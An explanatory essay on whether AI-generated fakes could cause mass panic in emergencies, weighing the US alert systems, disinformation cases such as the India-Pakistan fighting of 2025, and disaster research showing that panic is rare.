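# Could AI cause mass panic? False alarms, emergency rumours and what people do

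## What counts as panic, and how emergency warnings reach people

At about 2:20 p.m. Eastern time on 17 November 2026, television and radio stations across the United States interrupted their programmes for roughly a minute to carry a test of the national emergency warning system. The message said, "This is only a test. No action is required by the public," wording that Skinner (2026) had published beforehand in *FEMA conducts nationwide emergency alert test*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies, had announced the test in September. Social media users had still spent days telling one another that it pointed to a hidden emergency. *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* (ABC News, 2026) described falsehoods that included a fabricated video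 of President Donald Trump warning of a 90-day blackout. FEMA replied that there was "no secret emergency" (James, 2026, *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test*).

Episodes like this add to a wider worry about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request. It lets people with no special skill make a picture of an explosion that never happened or copy an official's voice. Some officials, researchers and journalists warn that such material could throw a whole population into panic or wreck the response to a real disaster. Many disaster researchers answer that the public rarely panics. A third group expects less dramatic harms, such as lost time, misdirected help and warnings that people don't fully believe. These groups disagree partly about facts, but much of the dispute arises because they use the word "panic" to mean different things.

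### Two meanings of panic

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, sorted definitions of panic into two groups. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) traced the older group to everyday speech and to the Greek god Pan, who supposedly could fill people with sudden terror when nothing threatened them. Panic in this sense is extreme, groundless fear, an emotion that a person can feel while sitting frozen in a chair.

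The other family of definitions is based on what people do. People who panic run, setting aside even the strongest social norms. The stock example is a parent who abandons a young child to save himself. Disaster researchers add that the person must see some chance of escape. On their account, the crew of a sunken submarine or miners trapped behind a collapsed tunnel do not panic, because they see no way out.

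Some writers have tried to combine fear and flight in one definition. The sociologist Neil Smelser called panic "collective flight based on a hysterical belief", which is broad enough to include investors who dump their shares. Others objected that terror need not lead to flight. Researchers who had studied fires and disasters also disputed the assumption that panic is irrational, because behaviour that looks senseless from outside often makes sense given what people in the building could see. Quarantelli noted that some of his colleagues wanted to drop the term from sociology.

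The term "panic" is too common to drop, so it needs a strict definition. Panic is flight, or some other act of self-protection, that is driven by fear and in which people lose control of themselves and disregard others. Mass panic is the same behaviour in a large share of a crowd or population at once. Nobody can observe self-control directly, and witnesses tend to infer its loss from the fact that people ran. Disregard for others is easier to establish, because survivors can say whether strangers helped them up or climbed over them.

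Newspapers often describe fear or flight as panic, but neither is enough on its own to meet this definition. A family that drives inland after a hurricane warning is doing what the authorities asked. Stockpiling is the hardest case to classify. Skinner noted that the United Kingdom and Japan have encouraged households to store food and water, and that new European Commission guidance calls for people to be able to support themselves for at least 72 hours in a crisis. Someone who buys bottled water after reading an alarming post may have a bad reason for doing so, but governments recommend keeping such supplies. A run on a shop can also happen without anyone panicking, if enough calm people buy a little extra on the same afternoon. Shoppers fighting one another for the last case of water, however, could count as panic.

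Whether a false alarm caused panic can depend heavily on what counts as panic, as a Swedish case shows. A radio station broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear plant accident that had sent radioactive clouds over southern Sweden. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later described large numbers of people fleeing. The media researcher Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues then surveyed the audience systematically. Fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1% had acted on it in any way, and nobody in the survey had fled.

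Newspapers reported that large numbers of people panicked and fled, but Quarantelli concluded that the panic was almost entirely a creation of the mass media. If panic means fear, a few people may have panicked. Quarantelli's figures cover belief and action but don't count fear separately. Listeners who took the programme for fiction had little to be afraid of, though, so the share who were frightened is very unlikely to have been more than a tenth. If panic means flight, the survey found none. It could have missed a handful of people who ran, but it is very unlikely to have missed the exodus that newspapers described.

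### From an official to a phone

In the United States, a public warning usually starts with an alerting authority, such as a county emergency office, a state agency, a tribal government or the National Weather Service. Most of the national warning system runs through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which FEMA operates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) describes it as a gateway between officials who need to warn people and the networks that can reach them.

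A county official authorised by FEMA writes the alert in approved software, marks the area at risk and chooses the channels. IPAWS, FEMA's alerting system, confirms the sender's identity and checks that the message fits a standard digital format, the Common Alerting Protocol. It then sends the message simultaneously to broadcasters, mobile phone carriers, government weather radio stations, internet services and state or local systems. A FEMA training chart shows this step taking seconds and lists sirens, billboards and car dashboards as other possible outlets.

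The most important of these channels here are the Emergency Alert System (EAS), which interrupts television and radio, and Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), which go to mobile phones in a chosen area. The FCC writes the rules for both and sets them out in *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order on reforming the two systems, and *Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA)*, a consumer guide.

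| | EAS | WEA |
|---|---|---|
| Where the warning appears | Television and radio, including cable and satellite | Mobile phones, as a text-like message with its own sound and vibration |
| Who delivers it | Stations and video companies, which take alerts from IPAWS and from one another | Wireless carriers, generally by broadcasting from cell towers to every compatible phone in range |
| How precisely it targets | By state, county or part of a county; the internet format allows finer areas | To the area the sender draws, with at most a tenth of a mile of overshoot on newer phones |
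| Who can decline | Stations must carry a president's alert; they carry state and local ones voluntarily, and most do | Carriers choose whether to take part; users can switch off everything except national alerts |

EAS therefore reaches people who are watching or listening, while WEA reaches people in the area whose phones are switched on. Nobody has to sign up for WEA, and a visitor from another state receives the same alert as a resident. Officials used it nearly 96,000 times between its launch in 2012 and the FCC's review of its guide in February 2025, mostly for local dangers such as storms and for missing children. No president has used IPAWS to address the whole country. The 2023 national test used both EAS and WEA, but the next one, in November 2026, used only EAS, so phones did not receive it.

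Emergency alert coverage in the US is incomplete. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2020 finding that only 70% of the population lives under a local authority with access to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). Elsewhere, a local official may have to ask the state to send the alert, which takes time. Streaming services are not required to carry Emergency Alert System (EAS) messages, although about half of consumers aged 18 to 34 rely mainly on digital media and streaming.

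Many people hear of a warning from someone else. The US National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on how the public responds to warnings, describes work on alerts aimed at small zones, which recipients forwarded to people outside those zones. Forwarding sometimes helps, because a second copy from a friend prompts someone to act sooner. It can also do harm, since a person told to shelter indoors may receive a neighbour's message to evacuate, which is correct for the neighbour but wrong for them.

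### Milling

Few people act the moment a warning arrives. Before acting, people reread it, look out of the window, ring a relative, check the news or see what the neighbours are doing. Researchers call this milling. The National Academies describe it as a process in which people work out whether they understand and believe the message, whether it applies to them and what to do about it. It happens with every kind of hazard and delivery technology, whoever sends the warning.

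Milling is only part of the delay. Families often will not leave until everyone is together, so someone may first have to go to a school or drive home from work. They then pack bags, gather pets and fill the car with petrol. Most of this is preparation, though it can look like panic on camera.

The delay before people act on a warning can be long enough to matter. In *Wireless Emergency Alert messages*, a study that simulated a gunman and an explosion on a college campus, only about one in five recipients took protective action immediately. Participants in a simulation have less at stake than people in a real attack, so the exact share deserves little weight, but people have also delayed after real alerts. In 2018, people in Hawaii received a false phone alert about a missile attack. Most of the residents whom University of Georgia researchers later surveyed had tried to verify it through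 social media, family or friends, according to Harlow, in *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert*. "People wanted multiple cues to validate the warning," the researcher Sarah DeYoung said in the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

Officials can shorten the pause by answering the questions people would otherwise ask. The National Academies' summary of decades of research supports messages that cover what to do, by when, where, the hazard and its consequences, and who is speaking. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues tested mobile messages with varying amounts of information and found that longer ones reduced people's urge to search for more information and confirm the warning. Seeing others already taking the advice also helps.

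Milling, or checking a warning before acting on it, leads to deaths when the danger is real and close, but it protects people from false alarms by giving them time to find out that there is no danger. It works only if the second source is independent of the first, and reposts of the same video are not independent sources.

### Five ways a false alarm can start

News reports tend to treat several kinds of false alarm as one, but who could have prevented a false alarm depends on its kind. A false alert is a warning of a danger that does not exist, sent through a real alert system. It can be an honest mistake, as in Hawaii. IPAWS checks that the sender is authorised and the message is correctly formatted, but it cannot check whether a missile is in the air, so it passes on an authorised official's error.

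An intruder can also send a false alert, and the FCC's 2026 order aims in part to protect EAS against hijacking. To the people who receive it, a hijacked alert looks the same as one sent by mistake, because both arrive by the official channel with the official signal. After an intrusion, though, security has to be fixed rather than training and procedures.

An imitation alert is a message, recording or image made to look or sound official but spread outside the official alert system. The system has not failed when one circulates, though people who were fooled may trust the system less afterwards.

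A rumour is an unconfirmed claim that people pass on to make sense of an uncertain situation. It may prove true, and it can start without anyone intending to deceive. In the days before the November 2026 test, outages hit Microsoft, airports and banks, and people looked for an explanation that connected them.

An AI fake is an image, video, voice or text that someone has made or altered with generative AI and presents as real. A video faked only with older editing tools is not an AI fake. A cloned voice reading a bogus evacuation order is both an AI fake and an imitation alert, and it also starts a rumour once listeners repeat the order to one another.

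Two broader terms overlap with all five. Misinformation is any false information, whatever the motive of the person spreading it. Disinformation is the part that people spread knowing it is false. The same clip can be disinformation when its maker posts it but only misinformation when an aunt who believes it forwards it to the family. Counts of false posts seldom separate the two, because motive is hard to determine.

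### What a threat model has to state

The claim that AI could cause mass panic is too vague to test because it leaves out who would cause the panic, and how many people would have to react, and in what way, for the prediction to count as correct. A threat model, an idea from computer security, supplies these details by specifying who could do what, by which route, to whom and with what harm.

Different claims about the fabricated blackout video need different evidence. One claim might be that a stranger after advertising money posts such a video on a social platform, that it reaches users in one country, and that a noticeable share of them buy more water and batteries that week than they otherwise would. Shop sales could support that claim or count against it. Another claim might be that viewers leave the cities in fear. Sales figures would be of very little use in testing that, and the evidence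 would have to come from traffic records or a survey like Rosengren's. Much of the public argument treats evidence of extra shopping as if it proved that people fled.

Building a usable threat model also requires working out what AI adds. People bought supplies and swapped rumours long before AI could generate videos, and a week of failing banks and grounded flights would have set them talking anyway. The right comparison is with the same week without the fake video. Researchers can't observe that week, so they have to approximate it, for instance by comparing people who saw the video with similar people who did not.

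Finally, the harm has to be something that happens to people or that people do. View counts are the easiest figures to obtain but the least informative about harm, because a view may come from a believer, a sceptic or someone who scrolled past. In Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026), Joseph Uscinski, a University of Miami political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, cautioned against reading viral posts about the November rumours as a sign that the public's beliefs had shifted.

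## The case that AI could set off mass panic

Few people who warn of mass panic have written out a complete threat model for it. One of the fullest is a fictional story, *Deep Disinformation* (2023), from a set that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) produced to start discussions. It is set in Denver in April 2026. An extremist group bombs the city centre, killing five people, and posts fake videos of first responders shouting that their radiation detectors have gone off, though there is no radiation. Residents try to flee, the roads jam, and unhurt people overload the hospitals because they fear they were exposed. CISA states that the events are hypothetical and do not represent the government's position.

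The story contains every claim that the argument needs:

1. Someone can make a convincing fake.
2. The fake reaches many people before a correction does.
3. Those people believe it.
4. Their belief leads to uncontrolled action on a mass scale.
5. The harm is large.

In Denver the fake follows a real bombing, when people already have good reason to expect worse, so the argument is stronger than it would be for a fake posted on an ordinary day. The argument also doesn't require a typical fake to cause panic. If fakes cost almost nothing to make, there will be a great many of them, and just one that causes panic in a large city could be a disaster.

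Academics have defended parts of this argument, but few focus on panic. Ali Asgary, who studies emergency management, and the computer scientist Maleknaz Nayebi come closest. In York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*, they write that digital disinformation can do significant harm "by spreading confusion and panic". The word "panic" does not appear in Beaty's (2025) article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, or in *Disasters and Disinformation*, Landicho and Trajano's (2025) paper from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. These writers worry about confusion, hesitation and slower rescue, but someone predicting panic would use the same evidence on how fakes spread.

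Risk surveys lend the view some general support. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the second most severe risk over the next two years, fifth for 2026 itself and fourth over ten years, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026). This category could include election lies and wartime propaganda as well as fake emergencies. The ranking is good evidence that respondents are worried about false information, but it doesn't show whether they expect anyone to panic.

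### Making a fake and getting it out first

Kolla and colleagues write in *AI-Accelerated Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios*, a July 2026 policy memo, that AI has cut the time needed to produce and spread disinformation from days to minutes and removed most of the need for skill. In *Riot Starter*, Stockwell (2026) counts at least 15 crises in which AI-made content or AI tools contributed to confusion, conspiracy theories or real-world harm, starting with the riots that followed the 2024 murders in Southport, England.

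People judge a warning partly by who gives it, so voice cloning can lend a false alarm credibility that a doctored photograph can't. In *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025), Adan Mirza, a doctoral candidate in Islamabad, cites a 2019 fraud in which thieves cloned a chief executive's voice and stole $243,000. The fraud shows that a cloned voice can get someone to act, though that is far from moving a crowd. Fakers have also imitated emergency officials. Ryan (2026) notes in *Disaster disinformation is bulldozing the community trust we rely on* that an AI-made video of a federal police press conference circulated after the Bondi Beach attack in Australia in late 2025.

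Beaty bases the claim that fakes spread faster than corrections on measurements of social media. A 2018 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that false news on Twitter reached people up to six times faster than accurate reports and that users retweeted it 70% more often. Engagement with a viral post can fall by half in under two hours, less time than most fact-checking takes. The Twitter study covered news in general and predates the consumer AI tools that appeared from 2022, so it supports the claim about reach but does not show that AI widens the gap. Beaty's more recent example is the Pacific tsunami alert of July 2025, when AI-made videos of giant waves drew millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond.

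Language differences may widen the gap further. Oh and colleagues cite researchers who saw state-backed propagandists use AI to cross language barriers after the 2023 wildfires on Maui, in Hawaii. A faker can publish in a dozen languages in one afternoon, while officials may issue corrections in only one or two. People who depend on the other languages would then hear the falsehood from many sources and the correction only from a relative, if at all.

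Corrections also need a working network. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, the military's telecommunications shutdowns kept people from finding out what had happened. Landicho and Trajano, writing for RSIS, argue that the resulting demand for news helped disinformation spread, and that people seeking advertising revenue exploited it with fabricated videos of destruction. A blackout also removes the second source that milling depends on. Landicho and Trajano do not report how many people inside Myanmar saw the videos, and the shutdowns must have kept some of the fakes from reaching them.

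### Why frightened people might believe it

Asgary and Nayebi begin their explanation of belief with mental shortcuts. People with time and a clear head can ask where a picture came from, but under stress they rely on quicker signs, such as whether it is vivid or whether a friend sent it. Emotional and sensational content attracts more attention and shares, so people are least inclined to examine the material most likely to spread.

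The York University researchers accept that milling is usual, but they worry that this checking takes longer as information becomes more complex, and that better fakes will make it harder still. Oh and colleagues add that the public is most susceptible to falsehood in a crisis, when it most needs accurate information and the journalists and officials who would normally correct errors are overwhelmed.

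There is little direct evidence that people believe AI-made images of emergencies. Asgary and Nayebi open their article with AI-made wildfire pictures that prompted a warning from the British Columbia Wildfire Service, and they note that some viewers' comments showed they took the images for real. But people who comment are a small and unusual part of an audience, so their comments can't show what share of viewers believed the pictures.

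### From belief to mass action

Sociologists who study disasters dispute this step more than any other. Asgary and Nayebi list consequences that include misallocated resources, delayed responses and "unnecessary or delayed evacuations", but they do not describe a case of panic. An unnecessary evacuation is mass action, but the people leaving need not be panicking.

Other sources claim more boldly that false or unverified information can cause panic. *Misinformation is now a crisis response threat*, from the resilience group EIS Council, warns that false narratives can trigger panic buying and dangerous evacuations. CISS, a Pakistani centre for strategic studies, says slow verification during military tension can lead to public panic. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* describes a scenario about a collapsing financial system, which experts wrote at workshops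 held by the think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. In it, customers cannot see their bank records, deepfakes surge online, and nobody knows what started the panic.

Bank runs fit the argument unusually well because a false rumour can do great damage without persuading everyone. A customer who doubts the rumour may still withdraw money for fear that other customers believe it. But a bank run, like a run on a shop, can happen without anyone panicking.

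The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026) reports panic that has already happened. It says people in China used AI tools to fabricate news about disasters and exams, and that the rumours "caused public panic" and disrupted emergency operations. AI wrote this summary, which the OECD says does not represent its official views. The summary does not describe what people did in response, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone fled or people were simply alarmed.

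A clearer case of mass movement comes from Kerala, in southern India, before the era of generative AI. During the 2018 floods, which killed nearly 500 people, WhatsApp users spread a false claim that a dam was about to burst. Ryan writes that emergency operations halted and that worried householders clogged the roads as they tried to escape the expected flood. The false claim set off large-scale flight and disrupted a real rescue, but Ryan does not describe people trampling or abandoning one another, and leaving was a sensible response to the message.

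Evidence that false claims can cause large harm is stronger, but much of it concerns harm that develops more slowly than panic. Oh and colleagues cite an estimate that about 800 people died and 5,876 went to hospital worldwide after drinking methanol as a supposed cure for COVID-19. AI had little or nothing to do with it, and the victims did not act as a crowd. The memo also reports that fabricated stories after the Maui fires took up investigators' time and slowed relief. Landicho and Trajano similarly worry that false reports can use up some of the short time rescuers have to find people alive under rubble.

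### When the people misled are commanders

In the most alarming scenario, a fake deceives a few commanders or ministers in a nuclear-armed state, which could do more harm than a fake that emptied a city. The usual example is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied responsibility, and on 7 May India struck targets inside Pakistan. Missile, drone and artillery attacks continued until a ceasefire on 10 May.

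An AI-made picture from those days showing Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins had 9.6 million views on X, according to Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a study for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. Another fake showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. Pham (2025), reporting for France 24, found users in both countries sharing satellite images of bomb damage, some fake or altered with AI.

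An altered video of Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, showed him admitting the loss of two fighter jets. RNZ (2025) quoted Nighat Dad, founder of the Pakistani group Digital Rights Foundation, as saying "The lip sync was nearly perfect." *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), from ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, traced the video to footage from 2024. The two most popular copies had about 825,000 and 365,000 views, and neither carried a Community Note, the correction that X users can attach to a misleading post.

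Much of the deception involved no AI. Khan and colleagues found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides, and that users also passed off video game clips as combat. Some users said openly that they wanted panic. The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian account with more than 460,000 followers on X, urged people to share anything that hurt Pakistan, true or false, and wrote "Let panic spread across the border." On 12 May, after the ceasefire, the same account circulated a forged government letter about a radiation leak in Pakistan. Others posted hospital photographs from the COVID-19 pandemic as proof of the leak.

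The most frightening item, a fake audio clip in which a senior Pakistani commander declared a nuclear alert, is also the least documented. Beaty and Mirza both mention it, but neither names the commander, says who made the clip, estimates how many people heard it or reports that any Indian officer took it seriously. ISD's review of false claims on X during the fighting does not mention the clip.

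A fake could push a government towards war by deceiving military officers or by stirring up the public. Commanders have radar, satellites and intelligence reports that the public lacks, so deceiving them depends on their having too little time to use these sources. Mirza argues that they might. India has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan's doctrine allows early use against a conventional attack, and a short decision window leaves little time for checking. In Modern Diplomacy, Mirza also describes a forged statement that makes civilians panic, news outlets that amplify the fear and politicians who respond with demands. The argument in South Asian Voices is similar, except that inflamed nationalism, rather than panic, pushes leaders into positions from which they cannot easily retreat.

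Wan (2026) makes the strongest claim, in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Wan writes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly including direct nuclear confrontation, and that future fakes might confuse the two sides more about events on the battlefield. The best evidence that fake news burdened the armed forces is an estimate by India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, that the military spent 15% of its time countering it.

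Evidence of other effects is patchy. South Asian Voices describes a student in New Delhi who panicked when she saw false television reports of a strike on her home town. It also says that footage of a supposed naval attack on Karachi spread fear among residents there and in Peshawar, but it does not mention anyone fleeing either city. ISD found that at least ten Indian news channels repeated the claim about Karachi's port, so broadcasters were certainly fooled or careless.

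The governments kept the fighting limited. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes "unprecedented levels" of false information but concludes that both sides tried to control how far they escalated, with less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. Undisclosed intelligence did alarm American officials on 9 May. The Stimson analysis suggests missile preparations or a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness as possible reasons, and does not link the alarm to any fake. ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025) quoted SIPRI's warning that attacks on nuclear-related sites, combined with third-party disinformation, had risked a nuclear crisis. But a year later SIPRI observed that both countries "took deliberate steps" to keep the conflict conventional, as Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*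 (2026) reported.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

Supporters of the panic argument have shown that people can make convincing fakes quickly, that these can reach millions before a correction appears, and that some viewers and newsrooms believe them. They have not shown what share of an audience believes them, or that this belief would lead to uncontrolled mass action, which they illustrate with fiction, a machine-written summary and a rumour from 2018. Large harm from false information is well documented, but supporters assert without showing that panic over an AI fake could cause such harm, or that a fake could bring a nuclear-armed state to escalate.

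## The case that people in emergencies rarely panic

Social scientists studied whether alarm leads to uncontrolled mass action long before fake videos were possible. Samuel Prince wrote an early study of Halifax, Nova Scotia, after a munitions ship exploded there in 1917. After the Second World War, the American government surveyed people in bombed German and Japanese cities, and in the 1950s its agencies paid for research on how civilians might react to newer weapons. From 1963, the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University, sent teams to earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and explosions in the United States and at least ten other countries.

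Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), in *Images of Disaster Behavior*, compared this research with what most people believe about disasters. In the field studies, officials had far more trouble getting people to leave than keeping them from stampeding. This contradicts the popular belief that people in danger flee wildly or collapse in hysterics. Most people also believe that victims sit dazed until outsiders rescue them, and that looters move in.

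When Hurricane Carla approached Texas and Louisiana in 1961, more than half a million people left the coast, by far the largest evacuation in recent American history at that time. But most residents stayed in their own areas, even though more than half the population had over four days' warning. About 35% stayed at home and another 22% moved only within their community, mainly to the homes of friends or relatives. When two hurricanes hit a New England city in quick succession, only 4% of the inhabitants evacuated each time.

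Those who do leave seldom abandon one another. After a sudden flood threat in Denver in 1965, the sociologist Thomas Drabek found that 92% of family members left together. Quarantelli and Dynes add that people fleeing still act as parents, neighbours and colleagues, and often help strangers on the way out.

By 1971 Quarantelli had studied panic for about twenty years, and outside war he could name only a handful of clear cases involving more than three or four dozen people. Three decades later he told the sociologist Lee Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had turned up "a very few marginal instances". Quarantelli knew the files best, but his judgement isn't a measured rate. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, concedes that without a full survey of disasters there is no statistical evidence that chaotic panic is rare. The centre's teams also went mostly to disasters that struck whole communities,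 where people usually had open ground around them. Quarantelli himself argued that panic shouldn't be expected in such places.

### The conditions for panic

Quarantelli and Dynes thought panic was possible only under an unusual combination of circumstances. People must think they are likely to be trapped in a confined space whose exits may be closing. They must face a sudden, direct threat to their lives and feel abandoned by those around them. They must also still see a way out, which is Quarantelli's condition of hope.

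Most people may not run even when they learn of an immediate danger. *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster* (Mawson, 2005) cites a 1951 study of adults who learned that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was imminent. Between 12% and 25% fled, and the rest moved about aimlessly or did something irrelevant.

Flight can also occur without these conditions. The military historian S. L. A. Marshall described seven occasions in the Second World War when infantry fled, each time after one or a few men had suddenly headed for the rear without the others understanding why. Mawson, an epidemiologist, suggests that the watching soldiers feared being left behind more than they feared the enemy. If that is right, seeing familiar people leave in a hurry can make others flee even when no new danger has appeared.

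The 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, which killed 165 people, came close to meeting every condition for panic. Roughly 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room, which had three exits, and smoke soon made one of them unusable. People queued calmly at the other two until smoke and flames entered the room, when some began to scream and push and others jumped over tables. Yet the sociologist Norris Johnson, working from witness statements to the police, found that waiters looked after the guests at their own tables and that people picked up those who fell. Clarke thinks more would have lived if the guests had felt the urgency sooner. Competition for the exits increased as the danger got closer, so the fire supports both the claim that panic is rare and the account of when it becomes possible.

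### From contagion to shared identity

Quarantelli noted that very few spectators joined in, even in the rare cases of extreme flight. This is evidence against the oldest theory of crowd panic, which came from writers such as Gustave Le Bon, whose book on crowds appeared in 1895, and the psychologist William McDougall. They thought a crowd was less intelligent than its members and more easily ruled by simple emotions. In their account, fear spreads from person to person until everyone's reaction is out of proportion to the danger. Instinct then overwhelms upbringing, ties between people dissolve, and each competes to survive. If this were right, onlookers should be swept up easily, and selfishness should grow with the threat.

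Johnson explains how people behaved in the supper club fire by arguing that they keep to their ordinary roles and manners in an emergency, so staff still serve customers and the old still go first. This is a good explanation of why people queue on smoky stairs, but it doesn't explain why they sometimes take risks for strangers that they would never take on an ordinary day.

Mawson starts from attachment, the bond that makes a frightened child look for a parent. Under threat, he argues, people try to reach familiar people and places, even when that means staying in danger or going back into it. Being with people they know calms them, and separation distresses them more than the physical danger does. People who flee are usually heading towards home or family as well as away from the threat. He describes four typical outcomes, which depend on how great the danger is and who a person is with.

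| | With familiar people | Alone or among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild danger | People draw together and mostly stay | Orderly departure, as when tourists leave ahead of a storm |
| Severe danger | People mostly stay close, and if they leave they go as a group | Intense flight towards familiar people and places, which observers often call mass panic |

The best support for this comes from a 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, where 50 of about 3,000 people died. The psychologist Jonathan Sime analysed 500 survivors' accounts that the police had collected. In one bar, all 13 people who died had been with family or friends when they learned of the fire, and were caught while trying to leave together. Nobody in the bar who had been separated from their group was seriously injured, because they reacted sooner. Staying with companions can therefore be fatal when it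 delays escape. However, a study of 1,444 people who evacuated the World Trade Center in 2001 found that they felt more able to act in uncertain situations when they were with people they knew, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study* (2011). That study covered how people left the surrounding area, when the difficulty was deciding where to go rather than starting to move.

The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher thought that both Johnson and Mawson had overlooked bonds that form during the emergency itself. In their theory, people can think of themselves either as individuals or as members of a group. Passengers on a normal train think of themselves as individuals, but a bomb or a fire gives them all the same problem, and they begin to see themselves as a group. They then care about one another's welfare, even though they are strangers, and expect help in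 return, which makes them less afraid and easier to coordinate.

To test this, Drury, Cocking and Reicher interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies for *Everyone for themselves?*, speaking to each for 45 to 90 minutes. The emergencies included sinking ships, stadium disasters, a hotel fire and a car bomb. They advertised in British national newspapers, asked those who replied to suggest others, and approached people who had been at the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield or at an overcrowded beach concert in Brighton in 2002. They then sorted the transcripts by whether the survivor had felt clear unity with the crowd as a whole, which 12 of the 21 had.

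Of the 12 survivors who felt united, 11 described a danger that everyone shared and eight said they had helped someone, compared with six and three of the nine others. Across all the interviews, survivors recalled 48 people receiving help from others and nine being treated selfishly. Most of the differences are in the predicted direction, but the groups are so small that different answers from two or three people could erase some of them. The cause of these differences is also uncertain, because someone who came away feeling close to the crowd might later remember both the danger and the kindness as more widely shared than they were.

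The London bombings of 7 July 2005 provided a larger set of accounts. Four bombers attacked three trains and a bus, killing 52 other people and injuring more than 700. Reicher and Drury report in Scientific American's *Crowd Control* that Drury's team gathered accounts from more than 140 people who were present, including 90 survivors from the trains. Most of those interviewed described a sense of togetherness, which they contrasted with the unpleasantness of an ordinary crowded journey. People shared water and tied tourniquets.

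Passengers on a rush-hour train are mostly strangers, and Mawson expects intense flight when strangers are in severe danger. The London accounts therefore favour shared identity over attachment as an explanation. They are weaker evidence against panic in general, because many passengers sat in the dark with few announcements and no idea when rescue would come, so they had no closing exit to fight over. The team also ran virtual-reality simulations of a fire in an underground station, which did include a way out. Participants assigned to one group, such as fans of the same football team, pushed less and helped more than those assigned to be unconnected shoppers, though they all knew the fire could not hurt them.

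### The World Trade Center, September 2001

Clarke begins with a construction worker on the 34th floor of the World Trade Center's North Tower, who said of the stairwell that "it was a mass panic". Another man, who arrived beneath the complex by underground train as the first plane hit, estimated that 95% of the people he saw outside were completely calm. Each man described only a small part of the event, but most of the accounts Clarke found were closer to the second man's. He credits the orderly evacuation with saving almost everyone below the floors the planes hit.

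Better evidence came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that investigated the collapse. In *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) drew names at random from lists of people with badges for the towers, which avoids the main weakness of appeals for volunteers. They interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, about 400 from each building, so percentages for either tower are accurate to within about five points.

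The investigators estimated that about 17,400 people were inside the towers when the first plane struck, and that roughly 2,150 of them died. In the North Tower, the impact cut off the stairs at the 92nd floor, and only about 107 of the some 1,500 dead were below that floor. In the South Tower, 11 people who had started the morning below the lowest floor hit were killed. Large-scale trampling on the stairs would have killed many more people on the lower floors. In National Research Council Canada's *WTC Disaster Shows Value of Evacuation Drills*, Guylène Proulx, a fire researcher who took part in the NIST work, called the evacuation itself a success.

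People in the World Trade Center's North Tower did not rush to leave on 11 September 2001. The median delay before starting out was three minutes for people up to the 76th floor and five minutes for those nearer the impact. The delay depended largely on their floor, the signs of damage they met and whether they looked for more information, a behaviour researchers call milling.

A second NIST study, Fahy and Proulx's *Analysis of Published Accounts of the World Trade Center Evacuation* (2005), coded 745 accounts that 435 survivors had given to journalists or published themselves. In the North Tower, about 16 workers sat in a conference room on the 64th floor for around an hour discussing what to do. In the South Tower, 96 people recalled an announcement, minutes before the second plane hit, that their building was secure and they need not leave. Sixty-nine ignored it and kept going, while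 16 stayed or turned back. Fahy and Proulx warn against generalising, because 72% of the survivors in this sample were men and people with dramatic stories were probably more likely to reach a newspaper.

The World Trade Center evacuation was a less severe test of whether people panic than it appears. Most people below the impact still had open stairs, and the towers stood for 56 and 102 minutes after they were hit. Two-thirds of the occupants had taken part in a fire drill in the previous year. The conditions for panic were much stronger above the impact, but almost nobody from there survived to describe what happened.

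### Why crowds crush people

Researchers attribute most trampling and suffocation deaths at stadiums and concerts to crowd density and bad design rather than panic. In a loose crowd, people can stop or step aside. But when they are packed so tightly that they touch on every side, a push from the back passes through the crowd to those in front, who have nowhere to go and may be unable to expand their chests to breathe. People at the back usually can't see that anyone has fallen, and they keep moving forward for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a good place near the stage.

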